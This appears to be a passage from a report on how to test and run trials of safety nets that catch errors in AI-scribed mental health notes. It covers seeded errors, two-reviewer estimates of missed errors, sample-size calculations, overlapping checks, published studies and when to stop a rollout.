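A severe error does less damage if somebody corrects it within an hour than if it stays in the record for a month. The total time that severe errors spend in patients' records is more informative than the median time to correction, which can hide the worst cases. Suppose a clinic corrects 30 severe errors after one day each and leaves ten uncorrected throughout a 30-day study. The median is one day, but the errors spent a total of 330 days in patients' records, and the uncorrected ones account for 300 of them. A trial could also use the record system's access logs to find out whether anyone opened a note before its correction.

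Harm matters most to patients, but it is probably too rare to be a trial's main outcome. Suppose 4% of notes contain a severe error and one in 50 of those errors harms someone, for example through a wrong prescription or a missed suicide risk. Harm would then follow 0.08% of appointments, and a trial would need about 59,000 appointments per arm to detect a halving of that rate. A smaller trial could still check whether each severe error caused harm. It should also look for harm from the safety net itself, such as when a false alarm leads a psychiatrist to delete an accurate warning.

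The trial should measure everyone's working time, including time spent answering flags in the evening. A check that takes a psychiatrist three minutes per appointment would add 42 minutes to a day with 14 appointments. The psychiatrist might make up part of that time by spending less time reading the notes.

### Planting known errors

Seeded errors can measure a safety net's detection rate, and American hospitals have used them to test their prescribing software since 2009. Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020) describe the test in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*. A hospital enters fictitious patients into its record system, and a clinician orders drugs for them, including some that could kill a real patient. The clinician records whether the software warns about each order. The test also includes harmless orders to identify software that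 warns about everything.

Hospitals' average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. In an earlier study that Classen and colleagues cite, hospitals had about four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every 5% increase in the score. Hospitals with good software may be safer for other reasons too, but few tests of medical software have any evidence linking their scores to patient harm.

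The prescribing test also shows why a vendor's own result isn't enough. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that a drug database scored 94% with all its alerts switched on. Hospitals using the same database averaged 61% to 69% over three years, largely because of how they configured it. Two of the researchers work for the database's maker, which has an interest in blaming the settings, but the lesson probably applies to automated checkers too. A hospital that raises the alert threshold to avoid false alarms will no longer get the detection rate the vendor advertises.

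A mental health service could test its safety net on a mix of sound notes and notes that each contain one severe error, planted for the test. If the net caught 60 of 100 planted errors, its true detection rate for such errors would probably lie between 50% and 70%. The service would need roughly 100 errors of each important type, because success at catching invented symptoms is weak evidence that the net would catch missing suicide-risk assessments.

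Testers can also plant errors in the conversation itself. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers planted 20 interpreter errors in simulated appointments. One scribe carried 11 into its notes and the other carried 12. This method tests more of the process than altering a finished draft, and it can test for errors that a comparison with the transcript might miss.

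A seeded error must never go into a real patient's draft, because the clinician might sign it. These rules would keep the test separate from real care:

- Use fictitious patients, preferably in a test copy of the record system. If the test has to use the live system, block letters, prescriptions and bills for those patients.
- Give every seeded note a unique code. Afterwards, someone who holds the full list deletes the notes and searches the live records for the codes.
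- To test auditors, alter copies of signed notes in a separate folder and leave the originals untouched.

Clinicians are harder to test because they check drafts partly against their own memory of the appointment. A psychiatrist could interview an actor during an ordinary clinic and, that evening, after also seeing real patients, review a draft note with planted errors. This would provide the missing figure for how well clinicians check drafts of their own recent appointments.

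Seeded errors don't reveal how many errors real notes contain, and they may be unusually easy to find. Fox and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios full of details that scribes tend to mishandle, but found errors in only 18% of the resulting notes. Errors appeared in 43% of notes from recorded British consultations, so ordinary conversation may be harder for scribes than scripts designed to cause errors.

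### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Two independent reviews of the same real notes can give an estimate of the total number of errors, including those neither reviewer found. If one reviewer finds 40 severe errors and the other finds 30, with 20 appearing on both lists, together they have found 50 different errors.

The first reviewer caught 20 of the second reviewer's 30 errors, or two-thirds. If that reviewer catches two-thirds of all errors, the 40 on the first list imply a total of 60:

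Estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) ÷ errors found by both

= (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

Both reviewers have therefore missed about ten errors. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70.

The method assumes that one reviewer's chance of missing an error doesn't depend on whether the other reviewer missed it. Suppose the notes also contain 25 wrong statements about how patients moved, and both reviewers have only the audio. Neither can find those errors, so the estimate stays at 60 although the true total is 85. The estimate will also be too low if both reviewers tend to overlook omissions.

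The estimate can be too high when the reviewers are good at finding different types of error. If one mainly finds false statements and the other mainly finds omissions, their lists might share only five errors, which would give an estimate of 240. Estimating each type separately would reduce this problem. Someone also has to remove false alarms from both lists before calculating the estimate, because false alarms are unlikely to match and would inflate the total.

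### Randomising clinics

A cluster-randomised trial assigns whole clinics to have the safety net or not. Both arms use the same scribe, and clinicians in both review their drafts as usual. If individual appointments were assigned instead, a psychiatrist who learned from a flag in the morning would probably check the afternoon's notes differently, even if those appointments had no safety net.

Reviewers shouldn't know which arm a note comes from, so the trial team has to remove any trace of the flags. The team also has to report severe errors to the clinic after counting them. Reading the notes sooner would protect more patients, but it would also give the control clinics a safety net.

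The calculation of the trial's size starts with the share of signed notes that contain a severe error. A rate of 4% is plausible. In the UC Davis pilot, physicians working with Taylor and colleagues found a potentially serious error in 5.3% of drafts, and about 3.5% would remain if clinicians corrected a third of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ = 4% to p₂ = 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs:

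Notes per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0004 = about 1,140

This treats every note as independent, but one clinician's notes tend to resemble each other. Some clinicians edit heavily and others hardly at all. If each contributes 40 notes and the correlation between notes by the same clinician is 0.05, the trial must be larger by a factor of:

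1 + (40 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.95

Each arm then needs about 3,350 notes from 84 clinicians. The correlation is an assumption, because nobody seems to have published one for severe errors in AI-drafted notes.

| Fall in notes with a severe error | Notes per arm if independent | Notes per arm with 40 per clinician | Clinicians per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% to 1% | 420 | 1,240 | 31 |
| 4% to 2% | 1,140 | 3,350 | 84 |
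| 2% to 1% | 2,310 | 6,820 | 171 |
| 4% to 3% | 5,290 | 15,600 | 390 |

These are minimum sizes. If reviewers catch only 60% of the severe errors, a fall from 4% to 2% appears as a fall from 2.4% to 1.2%, and the trial needs about 5,670 notes per arm. Clinicians at the same clinic may also share templates and habits, which can make their notes more alike. With ten clinicians per clinic and a correlation of 0.01 between different clinicians' notes, the original 3,350 notes per arm rises to about 7,450, or 19 clinics per arm.

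At 20 minutes a note and $60 an hour, reviewing 3,350 notes in each arm would cost about $134,000, or twice that with two reviewers. This is too much for most clinics but modest for a national health system buying scribes for thousands of clinicians.

A trial could also test whether clinicians can safely check less once the safety net is in place. This would need more notes, because the trial would have to rule out a small increase in errors. If the true error rate were 2% in both arms, ruling out an increase of one percentage point would take about 3,070 notes per arm, or 9,070 after allowing for clustering by clinician.

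### Two checks may catch the same errors

A hospital can't calculate the combined effect of two checks by multiplying their separate results. Suppose a batch of drafts contains 40 severe errors, of which clinicians catch 60% and an automated checker catches 35%.

| How the two checks overlap | Severe errors left |
|---|---|
| The checker finds only errors that clinicians miss | 2 |
| The checks are independent | About 10 |
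| The checker finds only errors that clinicians would catch anyway | 16 |

The middle figure is the product 40 × 0.4 × 0.65. In the worst case, 16 errors remain, as many as clinicians would leave on their own, so the checker adds nothing. Clinicians and the checker seem likely to catch the same errors when those errors read badly or contradict something nearby. The false "normal psychomotor activity" in Roth and Ayers' example could get past both.

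The interpreter study shows how two systems can share a weakness. Ten of its planted errors changed what the patient had said. One scribe reproduced eight of them and the other reproduced all ten, so eight appeared in both sets of notes. A hospital looking for mistakes by comparing the two sets would have found at most two of the ten.

A service can measure the overlap by giving clinicians and the checker the same seeded drafts separately and counting the errors that both miss. It should then test them together, because clinicians may read less carefully once they know the checker is running. Even if the checks are independent, the checker's benefit disappears if the clinicians' detection rate falls from 60% to about 38%.

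### What researchers have measured in mental health

The largest relevant study, *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026), compared what primary care notes recorded with what clinicians did about depression. It covered 20,302 notes from annual check-ups at two health systems in Massachusetts. A quarter came from visits with an AI scribe, and the rest came from visits with a human scribe, visits without a scribe in the same period, and visits without one the year before. The researchers matched the groups on age, sex, race and previous depression diagnoses.

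GPT-4o scored the psychiatric symptoms in each note from 0 to 10 in six areas. All six scores were highest with AI scribes. For negative emotions, the average was 2.05 with an AI scribe, 1.79 with a human scribe and 1.57 without a scribe in the same period. Patients' own answers to a depression questionnaire averaged 1.2 points in every group, so the patients with AI-scribed notes were probably no more depressed. Nobody compared the notes with recordings, so it is unclear whether the AI-scribed notes were more complete or made minor complaints look more serious.

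Clinicians were nevertheless less likely to act on depression when they used an AI scribe. They recorded a depression diagnosis, prescribed an antidepressant or made a mental health referral in 14% of visits with an AI scribe, compared with 17% of visits with a human scribe or no scribe in the same period. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of their doing so were 17% lower with an AI scribe than with no scribe. Castro and colleagues suggest that automation may make clinicians less active, much as autopilot can erode pilots' skills.

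Most of the gap came from diagnosis codes, which clinicians entered in 9% of AI-scribed visits and 12% of unscribed ones. Prescriptions and referrals hardly differed, so the result doesn't show that patients went untreated. The researchers had no data on individual clinicians, so they couldn't rule out that those who chose to use scribes already coded depression less often. The true uncertainty is also probably wider than the published range, because each clinician's visits resemble one another. But the finding is a good reason for a trial to track treatment as well as errors, since an accurate note won't help a patient if the clinician doesn't act on it.

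There is much less evidence on safety nets themselves. Yesil (2026), in *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors*, summarises a review of 52 studies of AI scribes, only four of them randomised trials. Few of the studies audited accuracy, and hardly any tracked errors or graded harm in routine care. Fox and colleagues cite a randomised trial with more than 48,000 scribe visits, but the trial relied on surveys to find errors. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Investigating ambient voice technology as a tool to increase clinical contact time* describes a new study in children's mental health services that will examine whether a scribe frees clinicians to see more patients.

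The closest example may be a system in Kenya that checks clinical decisions rather than scribes' notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, first offered AI feedback when clinicians asked for it. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits, so the company rebuilt it to run in the background as a "safety net". A trial of a similar check for notes should count every appointment, including those in which clinicians ignored the check, because clinicians at a hospital that buys it will sometimes ignore it too.

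### What should stop a rollout?

A rollout should stop if a trial large enough to detect a worthwhile benefit finds no clear fall in severe errors. Suppose the trial with 3,350 notes per arm found 134 notes with severe errors in the control clinics and 120 in the clinics with the safety net. After allowing for clustering by clinician, that result would be consistent with anything from a fall of two percentage points to a rise of about one. The safety net might still work, but the hospital would be paying for reviewers and adding to clinicians' workload without good evidence that it helped. The hospital could continue the trial in the existing clinics without adding more.

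Some results should stop a rollout even if total errors fall. One is an increase in wrong or missing suicide-risk statements, which fewer medication errors wouldn't make up for. Another is false statements repeatedly being added to accurate notes, which could happen if software corrects drafts automatically. The trial team should set these limits before seeing any results, and should pause for a safety problem without waiting for the usual standard of statistical proof.

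If the problem affects only some appointments, a narrower response may be enough. Biro recommends limiting an AI tool with severe deficiencies to suitable settings, or not adopting it. A clinic whose safety net fails in appointments with interpreters could stop using the scribe there and keep the scribe and safety net for other appointments.

Switching off a failed safety net leaves clinicians as the only check on a scribe that may be making too many errors. To decide whether to stop using the scribe too, the hospital needs to know how often clinicians make severe errors in notes they write themselves. A trial could measure this by including a third group of clinics that don't use a scribe. If 4% of signed notes had severe errors with the scribe and 2% without it, the hospital should stop using the scribe until someone fixes it, however much time it saves.
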